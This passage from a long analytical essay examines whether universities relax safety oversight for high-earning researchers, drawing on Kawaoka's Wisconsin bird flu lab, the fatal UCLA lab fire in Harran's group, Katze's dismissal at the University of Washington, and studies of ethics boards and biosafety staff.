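This contradicted the plan that Kawaoka had given NIH in May 2013, which said he had access to a "designated quarantine apartment". University officials attributed this to a misunderstanding between him and the administration. They had chosen home quarantine after consulting doctors and state health officials in 2012. According to NIH's letters, they were concerned that a hospital room would put stress on the researcher. Moritz later told The Intercept that the outside health experts had worried about the risk to hospital staff and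 using up an isolation bed. Ebright found the argument about stress unpersuasive because hospitals, unlike homes, have isolation rooms and staff to supervise patients.

The administration's plan was therefore weaker than the one Kawaoka had promised. If officials had been giving way to him, we would expect him to have wanted the weaker plan. The mismatch does show poor oversight, because the university let him promise the government a quarantine apartment that the university had not arranged.

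In letters of 16 and 17 December, NIH demanded that the university have a dedicated quarantine facility and allow no exposed skin in its high-containment laboratories. It also barred work with H5N1 strains that spread between mammals until the new quarantine plan was in place. The main letter gave the university until 23 December to respond fully. Otherwise, NIH would take enforcement action, which could include refusing to pay some of the grant's costs, or suspending or ending the grant. Sally Rockey, the NIH deputy director who oversaw research at outside institutions, was one of the two signatories.

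The university replied on 20 December, agreeing to use an isolation room at its own hospital after high-risk exposures to strains that spread between mammals or contained genes from the 1918 virus. It wrote that its doctors still had concerns but had agreed to provide the room so that the programme would comply with the terms of the grant. This is unusually clear evidence that money changed a safety decision, in this case in favour of the stricter rule. The revised plan still allowed home quarantine after high-risk exposures to other bird flu strains if the researcher started taking Tamiflu within five hours.

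The university also objected to parts of the criticism. Federal inspectors had visited its dangerous-pathogen programme ten times, most recently in August 2013, without calling its protective clothing inadequate. After the spill, a Department of Agriculture official had written that the researcher's equipment was appropriate, and the department changed its position only in December. Kawaoka had nevertheless ordered high-topped boot covers to close the gap at the ankle, and the university asked NIH to clarify the rule for other laboratories.

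The university began some of the changes before the threat. On 19 November, nearly a month earlier, it promised to retrain the researcher who pricked himself and rewrite the rules on needles, and it held the first training session that day. The new rules limited sharp needles to giving animals drugs and drawing their blood, and required a second person to be present when the animals carried certain viruses. But according to the record, the stricter quarantine plan and the boot covers resulted from NIH pressure. On 24 December, NIH accepted the changes and said that research on strains that spread between mammals could resume.

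In the model from the first section, the chance of an accident, *q*, is usually small, which weakens the case for enforcing a rule. NIH's threat made a large loss nearly certain if the university refused. Kawaoka's ability to leave gave him little leverage against this threat, because a university that defied NIH to keep him could have lost the grant that was part of the reason to keep him.

The Intercept examined 18 years of accident reports to NIH and found no other case in which NIH threatened to withhold funding. NIH often replied with a short thank-you email, even after some accidents with viruses that could cause a pandemic. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, said the agency was cautious about using "that stick". Moritz thought NIH had overreacted because of the political controversy over Kawaoka's research, which Tucker denied. If Moritz is right, Kawaoka's fame made NIH stricter with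 him than with other researchers.

The university later described the dispute much more mildly. Steven Ackerman, its vice chancellor for research, called the exchange "straightforward" in *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety* (2023). He said NIH had noted a discrepancy in plans for future high-risk exposures and the university had corrected it. His account is accurate but omits the threat to the grant. The public learned of the needle prick only after 18 months and of the spill only in 2021, so publicity did not influence the university's decision to change its plans.

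### The respirator hose

In 2014 the government stopped funding research that could make certain viruses more dangerous, which halted Kawaoka's transmission experiments. In 2017 it replaced the ban with special reviews. His project passed its review on condition that the laboratory take extra safety measures, which the government did not disclose. The experiments were about to resume in March 2019, and critics complained that the approval lacked transparency (Cushman (2019), in *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study*).

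On 9 December 2019, a trainee in Kawaoka's laboratory watched two experienced researchers collect nasal samples from ferrets. The ferrets had spent about a day in contact with other ferrets carrying either a modified H5N1 virus or a control strain. The trainee wore a respirator in which a blower pushed filtered air through a hose into a hood. Between two rounds of sampling, the hose came off the blower. The researchers reconnected it within seconds and radioed the laboratory's operations manager, who called the university's responsible official.

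The trainee followed the quarantine procedure while the responsible official consulted doctors, who agreed to end it. The responsible official and the biosafety officer then decided that they did not have to report the incident to NIH's Office of Science Policy, which oversees its biosafety guidelines. NIH requires an immediate report if an accident in a high-containment laboratory leads to an actual or potential exposure. In its later report to NIH, UW–Madison (2020) gave six reasons why there had been no potential exposure:

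- The researchers had handled the ferrets inside a biosafety cabinet, which draws air away from the user.
- The cabinet had a current certificate, and its gauge showed that it was working.
- The ferrets had been in contact with infected animals for only about a day and were not yet shedding virus.
- They were back in filtered containers when the hose came off.
- The researchers had already disinfected their equipment and protective clothing.
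- The trainee would have been breathing filtered air that remained in the hood.

Together, the reasons are fairly convincing. The third is the weakest, because the experiment was meant to find out whether and when these ferrets caught the virus. The fourth and sixth would still hold even if one of the ferrets had been infectious.

University staff did tell several other people about the incident. The table combines the incident report with dates from Ackerman (2023), his other article, and *Responding to Congressional inquiry related to oversight of research*.

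| Who learned of the incident | When |
|---|---|
| The Federal Select Agent Program, through which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture regulate dangerous pathogens | Immediately |
| The university's biosafety officer and the chair of its biosafety committee | Immediately |
| Kawaoka's programme officer at the NIH institute that funded the work | Within days, with a written summary on 19 December |
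| NIH's Office of Science Policy | Meetings in January, with a formal report on 10 February 2020 |
| The full biosafety committee | 5 February 2020 |

The Office of Science Policy recommended in late January that the university file a report, and received it 63 days after the incident. On 27 March the office replied that the university's actions "appear appropriate", according to UW–Madison's *Dec. 9, 2019*. The university treats this reply as support for its decision, but the part it quotes doesn't address whether the report should have come sooner.

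The journalist Alison Young criticised the university in USA Today in April 2023, and seven Republican members of Congress from Wisconsin then wrote to federal health officials. In their letter, published in WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher and Colleagues* (2023), they called the incident a potential exposure and asked what the government required universities to report. They said the CDC had considered the 2013 needle prick a "serious exposure", though the university regards it as low-risk. Ackerman accused Young of portraying a series of meetings with NIH as a delay.

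The two sides broadly agree on the dates. They disagree about whether a detached hose in a room with possibly infected animals is a potential exposure, which the university would have had to report to the science policy office at once. On its reporting form, NIH also asks for reports within 30 days of any other "significant" problem or accident. The university's six reasons don't address this category, and since NIH leaves the word "significant" open to interpretation, university employees had to decide whether the incident qualified.

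The university promptly told the select agent programme about the incident, and within days Kawaoka himself told the NIH institute that paid for the research. A sceptic could point out that the last office the university told was the one that had pressed it hardest in 2013, but if the university and Kawaoka had wanted to protect the grant by hiding the incident, they would not have told the institute that awarded it.

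### Did safety staff yield to Kawaoka?

None of the letters or reports on the two incidents mentions that Kawaoka might leave, let alone shows safety staff relaxing a rule because of it. This is only modest evidence that the possibility had no influence, because administrators would be unlikely to admit such a motive in a letter to NIH. Internal emails from the time of the rival's offer would be better evidence.

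Staff sometimes asked for more caution than they had to. In 2005, according to minutes quoted in *Courting Cash-Tajima-ushi Risks Deadly Return to 1918*, the university's biosafety committee required Kawaoka's laboratory to disinfect its drains regularly before he could work with the reconstructed 1918 virus. The committee did impose this requirement on one of the university's most valuable researchers, though the blog presents it as a sign of lax conditions, and perhaps it was. The official who insisted on Tamiflu in 2013 also went beyond the doctor's advice.

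Moritz said that Kawaoka was one of the most compliant principal investigators she had ever worked with, if not the most compliant, and worked very well with safety staff. She had defended the laboratory in public, so she had her own reputation to protect, but when The Intercept published her remarks in 2022, she was biosafety director at Colorado State University and no longer depended on Wisconsin or Kawaoka. Her account also fits the documents, in which Kawaoka promises a stricter quarantine than his university had planned, orders the boot covers and reports the 2019 incident to his funder.

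If she is right, Wisconsin is a weak test of the leverage claim. A star's ability to leave matters most when safety staff want something the star refuses to do, and there is no such conflict on record. In 2013 the university defended its own quarantine policy against NIH. In 2019 its staff made a judgement about a reporting rule, and there is no record of Kawaoka taking part. Even if both decisions were mistaken, they may not have been favours to him.

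Kawaoka also stayed at Wisconsin after the threat to his grant and a government ban that interrupted his best-known work for about five years. In August 2025, he was still leading influenza research there, partly with NIH money (UW–Madison's *Yoshihiro Kawaoka Leads Team in Keeping Tabs on Avian Influenza* (2025)). Moving to another American university would not have freed him from these restrictions, because NIH's conditions apply wherever its grants go. Moving could have freed him from a stricter rule imposed only by Wisconsin, but there is no sign in the record that the university ever proposed such a rule against his wishes.

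## Two professors their universities were slow to check: UCLA and the University of Washington

There is no record of a star researcher at Wisconsin resisting his safety staff, but professors at two other universities fell well short of the rules, and their universities did little until somebody died or made a detailed complaint. An inspector at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) found people working without protective clothing in the chemist Patrick Harran's laboratory. Two months later, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant there, suffered fatal burns. Employees at the University of Washington in Seattle complained about the virologist Michael Katze for years before the university removed him.

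Only the UCLA case is about laboratory safety. Katze's laboratory studied Ebola and influenza, but the findings against him concern sexual harassment and misuse of resources. His case is therefore evidence about the university's personnel and financial controls, not its biosafety.

### The inspection and the fire

Harran moved to UCLA from a Texas medical school in July 2008, with an endowed chair and $3.2 million to set up his laboratory. While UCLA renovated his permanent rooms on the fifth floor, his group worked on the fourth, in less than half the space and with no stockroom for the 2,000 to 3,000 chemicals he had brought. Brian Baudendistel reports these details in *Investigation Report* (2009). He interviewed Harran, his researchers and the university's safety staff for Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency.

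On 30 October 2008 Michael Wheatley, the safety officer for chemistry, inspected Harran's laboratory. He reported on 5 November that people were not wearing eye protection, gloves or lab coats, and said they must wear coats and gloves when handling hazardous materials. He also found too much flammable solvent outside the safety cabinets. The safety office usually gave professors 30 days to fix problems, although no written policy set a deadline. Harran emailed to ask whether he could wait to fix the problems until his group moved upstairs. Wheatley agreed, though he was only vaguely aware that the move was due some time in December.

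Witnesses disagreed about whether Wheatley had said lab coats were required. He remembered telling Andrew Roberts, the graduate student who accompanied him, that they were. Roberts remembered Wheatley saying they were optional, and Harran said he had heard this from Roberts. Baudendistel asked Wheatley whether he had called them optional. Wheatley could not remember, but he agreed that university policy did not require them at the time. Harran never asked Wheatley to clarify.

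On 29 December, 60 days after the inspection, Sangji was working with tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air. She was 23 and had worked for Harran for 11 weeks. She was drawing about 53 millilitres into a 60-millilitre plastic syringe when the plunger came out, and the liquid set her hands and clothes alight. She was wearing a synthetic sweater and no lab coat. She died 18 days later.

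Baudendistel records no return visit by the safety office between the inspection and the fire. Roberts told Baudendistel that he and a colleague had fixed most of the problems on Wheatley's list, but the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab fire probe criticized* reported that, according to records, most of them remained on the day of the fire. The solvent problem evidently remained, because after the fire Harran had two researchers remove several improperly stored drums from the room.

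Strictly enforcing the inspection report might still not have saved Sangji. Baudendistel concluded that an ordinary cotton coat would have given her far too little protection, and when a colleague wrapped his own coat around her, it burned too. She also needed training and a written procedure for the chemical, things the safety office rarely checked. Harran believed a cotton coat was enough. He said he had assumed that an experienced researcher, Paul Hurley, would show her how to transfer the liquid. Hurley thought he had probably helped her but could not recall doing so, and doubted he had ever read the manufacturer's instructions.

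### Could the safety office close a laboratory?

UCLA's written policy made the safety office responsible for monitoring compliance and gave it a role in enforcement. The office's director, James Gibson, said under oath that inspectors could shut a laboratory if they saw "something serious". He could not recall them ever doing so, or a professor refusing to fix a problem.

William Peck, who managed the laboratory inspections, said under oath that the office had no authority to enforce its findings, which were basically recommendations. If a professor did not correct a problem, the inspector issued another report. Peck could ask the director for help with serious problems, and he remembered discussing some with Gibson's predecessor, but not the outcome.

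Both men may have been describing the same situation, in which the office had a formal power that nobody used. An inspector whose manager thinks inspectors can only make recommendations is unlikely to close a professor's laboratory. The office was also thinly staffed. UCLA had about 2,000 laboratories, and Wheatley alone covered about 250 in chemistry, roughly one for every working day of the year. He had started inspecting that October, and Harran's rooms were among his first.

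### The prosecution

Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875 in May 2009 for four violations, including failing to train employees and failing to correct unsafe conditions in time. UCLA appealed but dropped the appeal in June, according to its student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2009).

After a criminal inquiry, Baudendistel concluded in December 2009 that Harran had knowingly exposed Sangji to a serious and foreseeable risk, and recommended charging both Harran and UCLA with involuntary manslaughter. Two years later, the Los Angeles County district attorney brought lesser charges, accusing Harran of four felony counts of wilfully breaking workplace safety standards, in what was thought to be the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory (Los Angeles Times (2018)). The district attorney also brought felony charges against the Regents, who govern the University of California.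 University officials called the charges outrageous and said they contradicted Cal/OSHA's first inquiry, which had found no wilful violations (Claims Journal (2012)).

Neither case reached trial. In July 2012 prosecutors dropped the charges against the Regents, who agreed to improve safety measures and create a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name. Kevin Reed, the university's head of legal affairs, told the Daily Bruin (2012) that her death was "a tragedy but not a crime". In the Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012), her sister Naveen said she wanted Harran in prison and compared him to a drunk who kills someone.

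Harran could have gone to prison for up to four and a half years. In June 2014 he accepted a deferred prosecution, which kept the charges pending while he taught summer chemistry classes to high school students, did 800 hours of community service and paid $10,000 (Fox News' *Deal settles prosecution of UCLA chemistry professor in lab fire death*). He told the court that what had happened in his laboratory was "absolutely horrible" and offered his condolences to Sangji's family, according to UCLA. In September 2018 a judge ruled that he had met all the terms and dismissed the charges nine months early, over the prosecutors' objections (Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*). No jury considered Baudendistel's conclusion that Harran knowingly put Sangji in danger, so it remains an allegation.

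The University of California spent nearly $4.5 million on lawyers for the two cases, according to The Scientist's *UC Spent Millions on Lab Death Case*. Almost 60 lawyers, paralegals and others billed for the work, and one lawyer charged $792,000. UCLA said that it had a right and an obligation to defend itself and its professor, and that the money came from the university system's self-insurance programme (Los Angeles Times, 2014).

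This was more than UCLA had spent on setting up Harran's laboratory, but the spending doesn't show that the university would have abandoned a less valuable employee. UCLA was itself a defendant for the first seven months, and a conviction of its professor would have damaged it too.

The legal fees, the fine and the scholarship add up to about $5 million. That is about a quarter of the $20 million invented for *H*, the cost of an accident to the university, in the model of enforcement. At $5 million, removing a 1% chance of such a fire would have been worth only about $50,000 to UCLA.

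### What UCLA changed

UCLA bought flame-resistant lab coats and rewrote its procedures for dangerous chemicals within months (Daily Bruin (2009)). It also inspected laboratories more often and in early 2011 opened a Center for Laboratory Safety to study which safety practices work (Daily Bruin (2011)). The 2012 agreement extended the improvements to other University of California campuses.

Unsafe habits continued after the first reforms. When Baudendistel went to interview a graduate student named Matthew Graf in September 2009, he found him at a laboratory bench without a lab coat. Graf had also been without a coat in 2007, when he spilled burning alcohol on himself in another professor's laboratory and spent about a week in hospital. UCLA had failed to report that accident to the state, which later fined it $23,900. Cal/OSHA also issued $67,700 in fines for violations it said had occurred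 since Sangji's death, though UCLA disputed them (Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*).

### Did UCLA treat Harran differently?

UCLA had reason to keep Harran happy, because it would have lost much of its $3.2 million investment if he had left. But he had only just arrived, and there is no sign that he had another offer or threatened to go. The one clear favour on record is the extra time Wheatley gave him, and the obvious reason was that Harran's rooms were temporary. Wheatley was also lenient about the laboratory's missing safety documents, which he left out of his report because the group was new and he had not yet given it a safety manual.

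There is much more evidence that UCLA left professors alone in general. Baudendistel found that safety staff knew people in virtually all the university's laboratories routinely worked without lab coats. Peck had listed the most common violations in 2000, including missing protective equipment, and found the same problems about four years later. He said it was "hard to convince the professors", and that if they did not enforce the rule, nobody did. When Graf caught fire, his professor treated the fire as minor and the safety office took no further action. Inspectors had also faulted other laboratories in Harran's building, and an accident in one of them injured a student a week before Sangji's fire (Los Angeles Times' *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire*).

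If UCLA would have treated an ordinary professor the same way, Harran's value to the university cannot explain how it treated him. Lab coats are cheap, and it is hard to imagine a professor resigning over them, so a university that weighed the costs would probably have enforced the rule even with only $50,000 at stake. It seems more likely that nobody at UCLA weighed them.

UCLA was slow to check Harran partly because it had weak powers to enforce safety. It had no firm rule on lab coats and no deadline for repairs, though it could have written both at any time. Tenure explains little of the delay, because nobody had tried to discipline him before the fire.

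Leverage could still have worked more generally, because professors as a group bring in research money and administrators may have learned long ago not to bother them. Peck was talking about professors in general, so interviews with oversight staff about powerful investigators are a better guide to that possibility.

UCLA also kept Harran after the fire. His laboratory announced a new NIH grant in June 2014, the month of his agreement with prosecutors (Monforton (2014)), and he was still a professor there when the judge dismissed the charges. Grant income may have helped him, but UCLA had another reason to keep him, because it was arguing that the fire was an accident and not a crime, and dismissing him would have undercut that argument.

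### Complaints about Katze

Katze was a more obvious star. He had led his Seattle laboratory, one of the biggest virus laboratories in the country, for nearly 30 years. He had about $30 million in active federal grants when the university began to investigate him in 2015, according to BuzzFeed News' *He Thinks He's Untouchable*. That is probably the total for multiyear awards, so the university's yearly overhead would have been far smaller. Grants also paid more than half of his salary of over $260,000.

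The university had received at least seven complaints about him before the one that led to his removal. The table includes the main ones BuzzFeed News describes.

| When | Complaint | What the university did |
|---|---|---|
| From 2006 | Drunkenness in the laboratory, pornography on a university computer, insults and retaliation | Sent letters and admonishments, but never suspended him |
| 2007 | Excessive fees to a company whose board he sat on | Did not investigate |
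| 2013 | Hiring a woman for sex and to accompany him on business trips | Ran an audit, which found that she had travelled as an employee, although she and Katze had shared a hotel room |
| July 2015 | Sexual harassment of an administrator, who also went to the police | Barred him from the laboratory in August and investigated |

Around the time of the 2013 complaint, Katze's department head asked him whether he was living with a subordinate. He said no, and no one raised the subject again for two years.

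### What the investigators found

The university's investigator, Ian Messerle, interviewed 26 current and former employees and colleagues and read years of texts and emails. In January 2016 he concluded that Katze had broken the sexual harassment policy with two employees. Katze had hired one of them on the implicit condition that she submit to his sexual demands, much as the anonymous complaint had alleged in 2013. He had made sexual comments to the other and, while drunk, tried to kiss or touch her. A separate inquiry by the School of Medicine found that he had misused university resources, for example by asking an employee to do his chores and solicit a prostitute, and recommended a full audit.

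Messerle did not uphold every allegation. The second employee said that Katze had exposed himself to her, but Messerle found no substantial evidence of this and suggested that the employee might have made it up. The police did not pursue the allegation.

Katze denied harassing anyone and admitted only to a "personal" relationship with the first woman. His lawyer called the charges false and said the facts would clear him. Katze had told Messerle, "My job is to get grants", and dismissed as unimportant questions about how he treated his staff.

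On the day of her complaint, the second employee texted the first that Katze thought he was untouchable. Most of the employees and students who described working for him told Messerle that complaining to the administration would have been useless. Many believed that Katze would escape punishment because earlier complaints had led to none. This is good evidence that the university's inaction discouraged people from complaining, but it doesn't show that his grants caused the inaction. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that people excuse bad behaviour from productive scientists, but he was an outsider giving a general opinion.

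The grants gave Katze power over his staff. They paid both women's salaries, $85,800 and $75,732 a year, which Messerle found were much higher than the university's standard for their jobs and experience. A PI who decides whom to hire and how much to pay them can reward silence and punish complaints. Messerle said the fear of retaliation was unlike anything he had seen in earlier investigations. Katze's control of grant money could therefore have delayed sanctions by keeping employees quiet, even if no administrator worried about losing him.

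### The dismissal

Once the administrator complained in July 2015, the university acted against its own financial interest. It barred Katze from his laboratory the next month, while his grants were still active, and in January 2016 it told his funders that he had lost access. His projects then ended or went to other researchers, and the Department of Defense revoked an $8.6 million contract.

To prevent this, Katze sued the university in December 2015 for violating his tenure rights and asked the court to stop it from telling his funders about the ban. He lost, and he also lost a suit to keep the investigation documents secret. He then discussed moving some of his old grants to a laboratory at Columbia University, but the University of Washington blocked a job there, saying he could have only one employer at a time. Most of Paul Aisen's sponsors had followed him to USC, but Katze's grants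 gave him little to bargain with once his funders knew he could not enter his own laboratory.

Katze's laboratory closed in April 2016. Both women lost their jobs before he did. One resigned as part of a $150,000 settlement. The other refused $30,000 to settle and resign, then lost her job when the laboratory closed. Katze stayed on the payroll, although the university moved to cut his salary because of the lost grants.

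A faculty panel began considering Katze's case in February 2016 and decided to dismiss him. The university's president, Ana Mari Cauce, upheld the decision in August 2017 (Associated Press (2017)). The university said that it had never dismissed a tenured professor through its formal process, though it had fired three in 1948 over alleged Communist ties (BuzzFeed News' *In Unprecedented Move, The University Of Washington Just Fired A Professor*). Inside Higher Ed reported that the dismissal surprised some people because Katze seemed just the kind of professor a university would protect.

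### Why did it take so long?

Procedure and tenure best explain the last 18 months. Katze was entitled to a hearing before other faculty, and by then the university had little of his grant income left to protect. The university later took similar steps against another professor, John Sahr. It sent him home immediately while it investigated his conduct with students. When it dismissed Sahr, it said its process was designed to ensure thorough consideration before it reached a conclusion (University of Washington's *UW statement on the termination of Professor John Sahr* (2020)).

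The nine years before that are harder to explain. Tenure can't explain all of them, because Katze received it only in 2009, after several of the complaints. The university also had the power to act, since it barred him within about a month in 2015. Norm Arkans, a university spokesman, said it had acted as soon as it received specific allegations of sexual harassment, but conceded that somebody had probably missed a pattern in the earlier complaints. But the 2013 complaint was also fairly specific. It was harder to investigate because it was anonymous, but the university could have checked Katze's answers more carefully.

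The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, which was paying Katze under a $1.2 million research contract, did audit his spending. It ended the contract in 2015 and recovered money for services he had not performed. North Carolina was losing money on Katze, while his own university was collecting overhead on his grants. The difference in scrutiny is what we would expect if that income made his employer less inclined to investigate. But North Carolina could also see that it had not received work it had paid for, and this alone may have prompted the audit.

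The record supports the conclusion that the university took a long time to act, but doesn't establish why. Grant income is a plausible cause, and so is a habit of handling each complaint separately and taking a professor's word. The best test would be to compare how the university handled similar complaints about professors with small grants in the same years, but no such comparison is on record. If the money did protect Katze, it stopped doing so once an employee made a detailed complaint under her own name.

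## What oversight staff say about powerful investigators

The University of Washington and UCLA were both slow to act, but two cases can't show how often universities are lenient with scientists who bring in money. The people who oversee hundreds of laboratories or studies are better placed to know, and several researchers have interviewed, surveyed or shadowed them.

### Ethics boards

American universities have institutional review boards, committees that approve research on human subjects before it begins. Like biosafety committees, they consist largely of the scientists' own colleagues. For *Members of the Same Club*, the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman (2011) contacted board leaders at 60 institutions, every fourth one among the 240 with the most NIH funding. Leaders at 34 took part, and he interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members in all.

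Many of the ethics board staff interviewed thought they had little power, or only as much as they needed. One administrator said that her board merely followed the regulations. Klitzman (2011) argues in *The Ethics Police?* that boards have more discretion than they admit, because they interpret the same regulations differently and researchers had no established way to appeal. Other interviewees claimed more power. A former chair, for example, said that scientists had to do things "our way".

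A board's power depended partly on who sat on it. One interviewee said his board met less resistance because its chair was also a department head. Junior members could be more timid. In *From anonymity to “open doors”* (Klitzman, 2012), an interviewee describes a scientist new to the board who was appalled by a colleague's badly planned study but unwilling to approach him about it. But a trainee doctor on another board kept telling senior doctors in his own department what was wrong with their studies, even after the board told him he could step aside.

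Investigators who blamed a board for delays sometimes complained to the institution's leaders, who then put pressure on the board or sent studies to a commercial one. Sending studies elsewhere is the closest thing in the interviews to a scientist threatening to leave. A chair whose institution had started using a commercial board said the real delays were often in other offices, such as the one handling grants and contracts.

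Some boards worked hard to keep investigators happy. One director removed 12 members, most of whom did not want to talk to investigators before meetings, and described the board's outreach as marketing. He also said that drug companies send more studies to institutions with quick reviews, though he thought a board could be quick without lowering its standards.

Interviewees also described conflicts of interest unrelated to fear of a star. A co-chair said that when one investigator came to explain his study, the friendly atmosphere was "like a *locker room*". At another university, the president blocked a study of whether low-paid employees had the same access to health care as better-paid ones. The official reason was the confidentiality of health records, but the interviewee thought the university had an interest in avoiding an embarrassing result, which would mean that self-interest made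 it stricter with its researchers.

No one Klitzman quotes on conflicts of interest or on the boards' power says that a board was lenient because an investigator had large grants. This is only weak evidence that grants don't have that effect, because his questions were about research integrity in general. He also relied on what board members told him, without observing meetings or interviewing the investigators. His 46 interviews can show that leaders sometimes press a board, but not how often they do so or how often the board gives in.

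Friendship between reviewers and investigators, and the caution of junior members, probably affect biosafety committees much as they affect ethics boards. But biosafety officers have a harder job in one respect, because an ethics board can stop a study by withholding approval, while an officer who finds a violation may have to interrupt work that is already under way and paid for. The findings on ethics boards may therefore understate how easily a powerful scientist can ignore an inspector.

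### A survey of biosafety staff

In March and April 2024, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) surveyed members of a biosafety association and the contacts listed with NIH for biosafety committees. Of the 1,096 people who received the survey, 541 answered at least part of it, and the analysis covers the 520 who worked in the United States.

The survey covered two kinds of risky research. Dual-use research of concern is life science research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens involves making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, so that it might cause a pandemic. Respondents said whether their workplace did such research, and rated the funding for its oversight, the difficulty of applying the rules and the channels for reporting non-compliance, such as anonymous hotlines.

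Institutions with more safety staff were more likely to do dual-use research, and their staff rated the reporting channels more highly.

| Biosafety and biosecurity staff | Conducts dual-use research of concern | Reviews dual-use risks beyond what the policy requires | Effectiveness of reporting channels (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 17% | 45% | 3.42 |
| 3 | 21% | 49% | 3.70 |
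| 4 | 43% | 66% | 3.77 |
| 5 or more | 56% | 56% | 3.99 |

Safety offices have more staff where the research is most dangerous, which may be evidence that universities don't keep them small to please their stars. But large institutions have more staff and more research of every kind, and five people may still be too few for the laboratories they oversee. The ratings also don't show that hiring more staff would improve reporting, because respondents were judging their own employers and perhaps their own work.

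Money for oversight was scarce. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), respondents at universities and colleges rated funding for oversight at an average of 2.87 for select agents (dangerous pathogens and toxins regulated by law), 2.13 for dual-use research and 1.83 for enhanced pathogens. Gillum and colleagues point out that institutions must follow the policies on the last two kinds of research to receive federal funding, but that the policies provide no money for compliance.

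The article reports nothing about pressure from PIs. A good rating for a hotline doesn't show whether such pressure exists, because a university can receive a complaint and do little about it, as the University of Washington did for years with Michael Katze. The data are also limited, since more than half of the respondents did not give their years of experience, and several may have worked at the same institution.

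### Biosafety officers who lost control of their work

For *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Huising watched biosafety officers at work for about two years at a research university she calls Eastern. She compared them with the university's health physicists, who oversee radioactive materials. The two groups had similar qualifications and formal powers and shared responsibility for 71 laboratories.

Researchers in those laboratories grumbled about both groups, but they complained to managers only about the biosafety officers. Managers responded by making the officers turn their expertise into written procedures that other staff could apply, and the officers lost control of much of their work. *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes* (Huising, 2014) describes how experts can gradually lose their legitimacy within an organisation through repeated questioning of this kind.

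The health physicists dealt with the same powerful professors but kept their authority. Huising attributes the difference to how the two groups worked. The health physicists were in the laboratories two or three times a month, collecting waste and checking for contamination. They also did favours. When building work forced a demanding professor into a smaller space, they lent him their own laboratory and carried his refrigerators there.

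The biosafety officers left the waste to others, visited about once a year and dealt mainly with PIs. One officer spent 90 minutes explaining the requirements for a new institute to its laboratory manager, who came away with a list of 19 tasks and no written instructions. The officers were eager to be on good terms with eminent scientists, and a car nearly hit one officer as he ran across a street to greet a famous PI.

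An officer who lost a dispute at Eastern might sincerely have told an interviewer that professors were too powerful, even though unhelpful advice had caused much of the trouble. The researchers' power still mattered, because their complaints reached managers who could overrule the officers. But those managers already wanted to standardise safety work, and the complaints gave them a chance to do so.

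The health physicists' good relations also had a drawback. One explained that if you fix a problem on the spot, nobody complains and "there is no record". This may well be the quickest way to make a laboratory safe, but it means the university can't see which professors keep breaking the rules.

### Writing penalties for professors

Eastern was reorganising its safety work because inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had recorded more than 3,000 violations there, nearly all minor. In the settlement, the university agreed to describe the consequences of breaking safety rules. For *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (2013), Huising and Silbey observed the committee that had to decide what they would be.

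The guidelines grew from two pages to 12 over hundreds of hours of negotiation, largely through added qualifications and guiding principles. One principle was that no incident carried a "mandatory sentence". Minor incidents would lead to a conversation with no written record, while very serious ones could lead to dismissal or the closure of a laboratory.

The university's lead attorney insisted that principal investigators (PIs) had to accept responsibility, but she said of one professor, whom she named, that "no one is going to tell him what to do". She said the department would have to "pick up the slack" in such cases. A facilities coordinator joked that staff could take a problem up the hierarchy one step at a time, and the PI would reply "don't bother me" at each step until the problem reached a departmental committee.

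The head of radiation protection could recall only three cases in more than 25 years that went higher, to the university-wide committee. In one of them, the president recommended the most severe penalty, dismissal, for a scientist who had deliberately broken the rules.

Huising and Silbey conclude that the new system shielded professors from consequences, while support staff kept the laboratories safe by monitoring them and correcting problems. They say professors were shielded because of scientists' high status and tradition of autonomy. They do not compare professors who have large grants with those who have small ones. They also report a fair complaint from the scientists, who were formally responsible for defects such as broken fume hoods but had to wait for the university's overworked facilities office to repair them.

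### Funding and safety violations

*Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) comes closest to testing whether money matters. It analyzes inspection records from 2006 to 2010 for 236 laboratories at a research university. The university appears to be Eastern again, so the three studies probably describe one institution. Inspectors recorded 5,057 violations, ranging from untidiness to mishandled chemical waste, an average of 6.6 per laboratory per year.

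Better-funded laboratories had more violations, even after Basbug and colleagues adjusted for the number of people in the laboratory, its department, and the PI's publications and background. They estimate that a laboratory whose PI has twice the funding has about 0.5 more violations a year, or 7% of the average. They found a similar effect when they followed the same laboratories over time, though it was significant only at the 10% level. Laboratories with funding in the university's top 5% had about 5.6 more violations a year than those with funding below the median.

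Tenured PIs also had about three more violations a year than untenured ones, but this difference disappeared once the analysis included funding. Tenure may therefore matter less than the funding that tends to come with it.

At least part of the effect of funding has an innocent explanation. A PI with more money can run more experiments and buy more chemicals, and publications are only a rough measure of that activity. Huising and Silbey also observed that scientists often win more money than their space can accommodate, and crowd their laboratories with new staff.

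The violation counts also don't measure how lenient the inspectors were. The inspectors recorded violations at the best-funded laboratories, which is evidence that they weren't simply ignoring problems there. If they overlooked some violations to avoid upsetting important professors, the true difference between rich and poor laboratories is larger than the recorded one.

Basbug and colleagues used 105 interviews with safety staff to study what happened after inspections. One interviewee called a professor with a prestigious chair "sort of untouchable". Another had emailed his findings to a PI under his own name, and the PI was outraged that someone who wasn't a professor had criticised the laboratory. Some PIs denied that the rules were relevant, some disputed the findings, and others left the repairs to a student or laboratory manager. One laboratory had the same problems for several years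 until a departmental committee intervened.

If a laboratory kept failing inspections, a third letter warned the PI that the university would close it and notify the federal agencies that funded it. Professors always responded to that letter, although the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations. It had closed laboratories for financial misconduct and scientific fraud. Federal funding gave the people enforcing the rules leverage, as it did at Wisconsin, where NIH's threat to a grant quickly produced a stricter quarantine plan. Status seems to have let these professors delay compliance but not avoid it, and Basbug and colleagues stress that they were a small minority.

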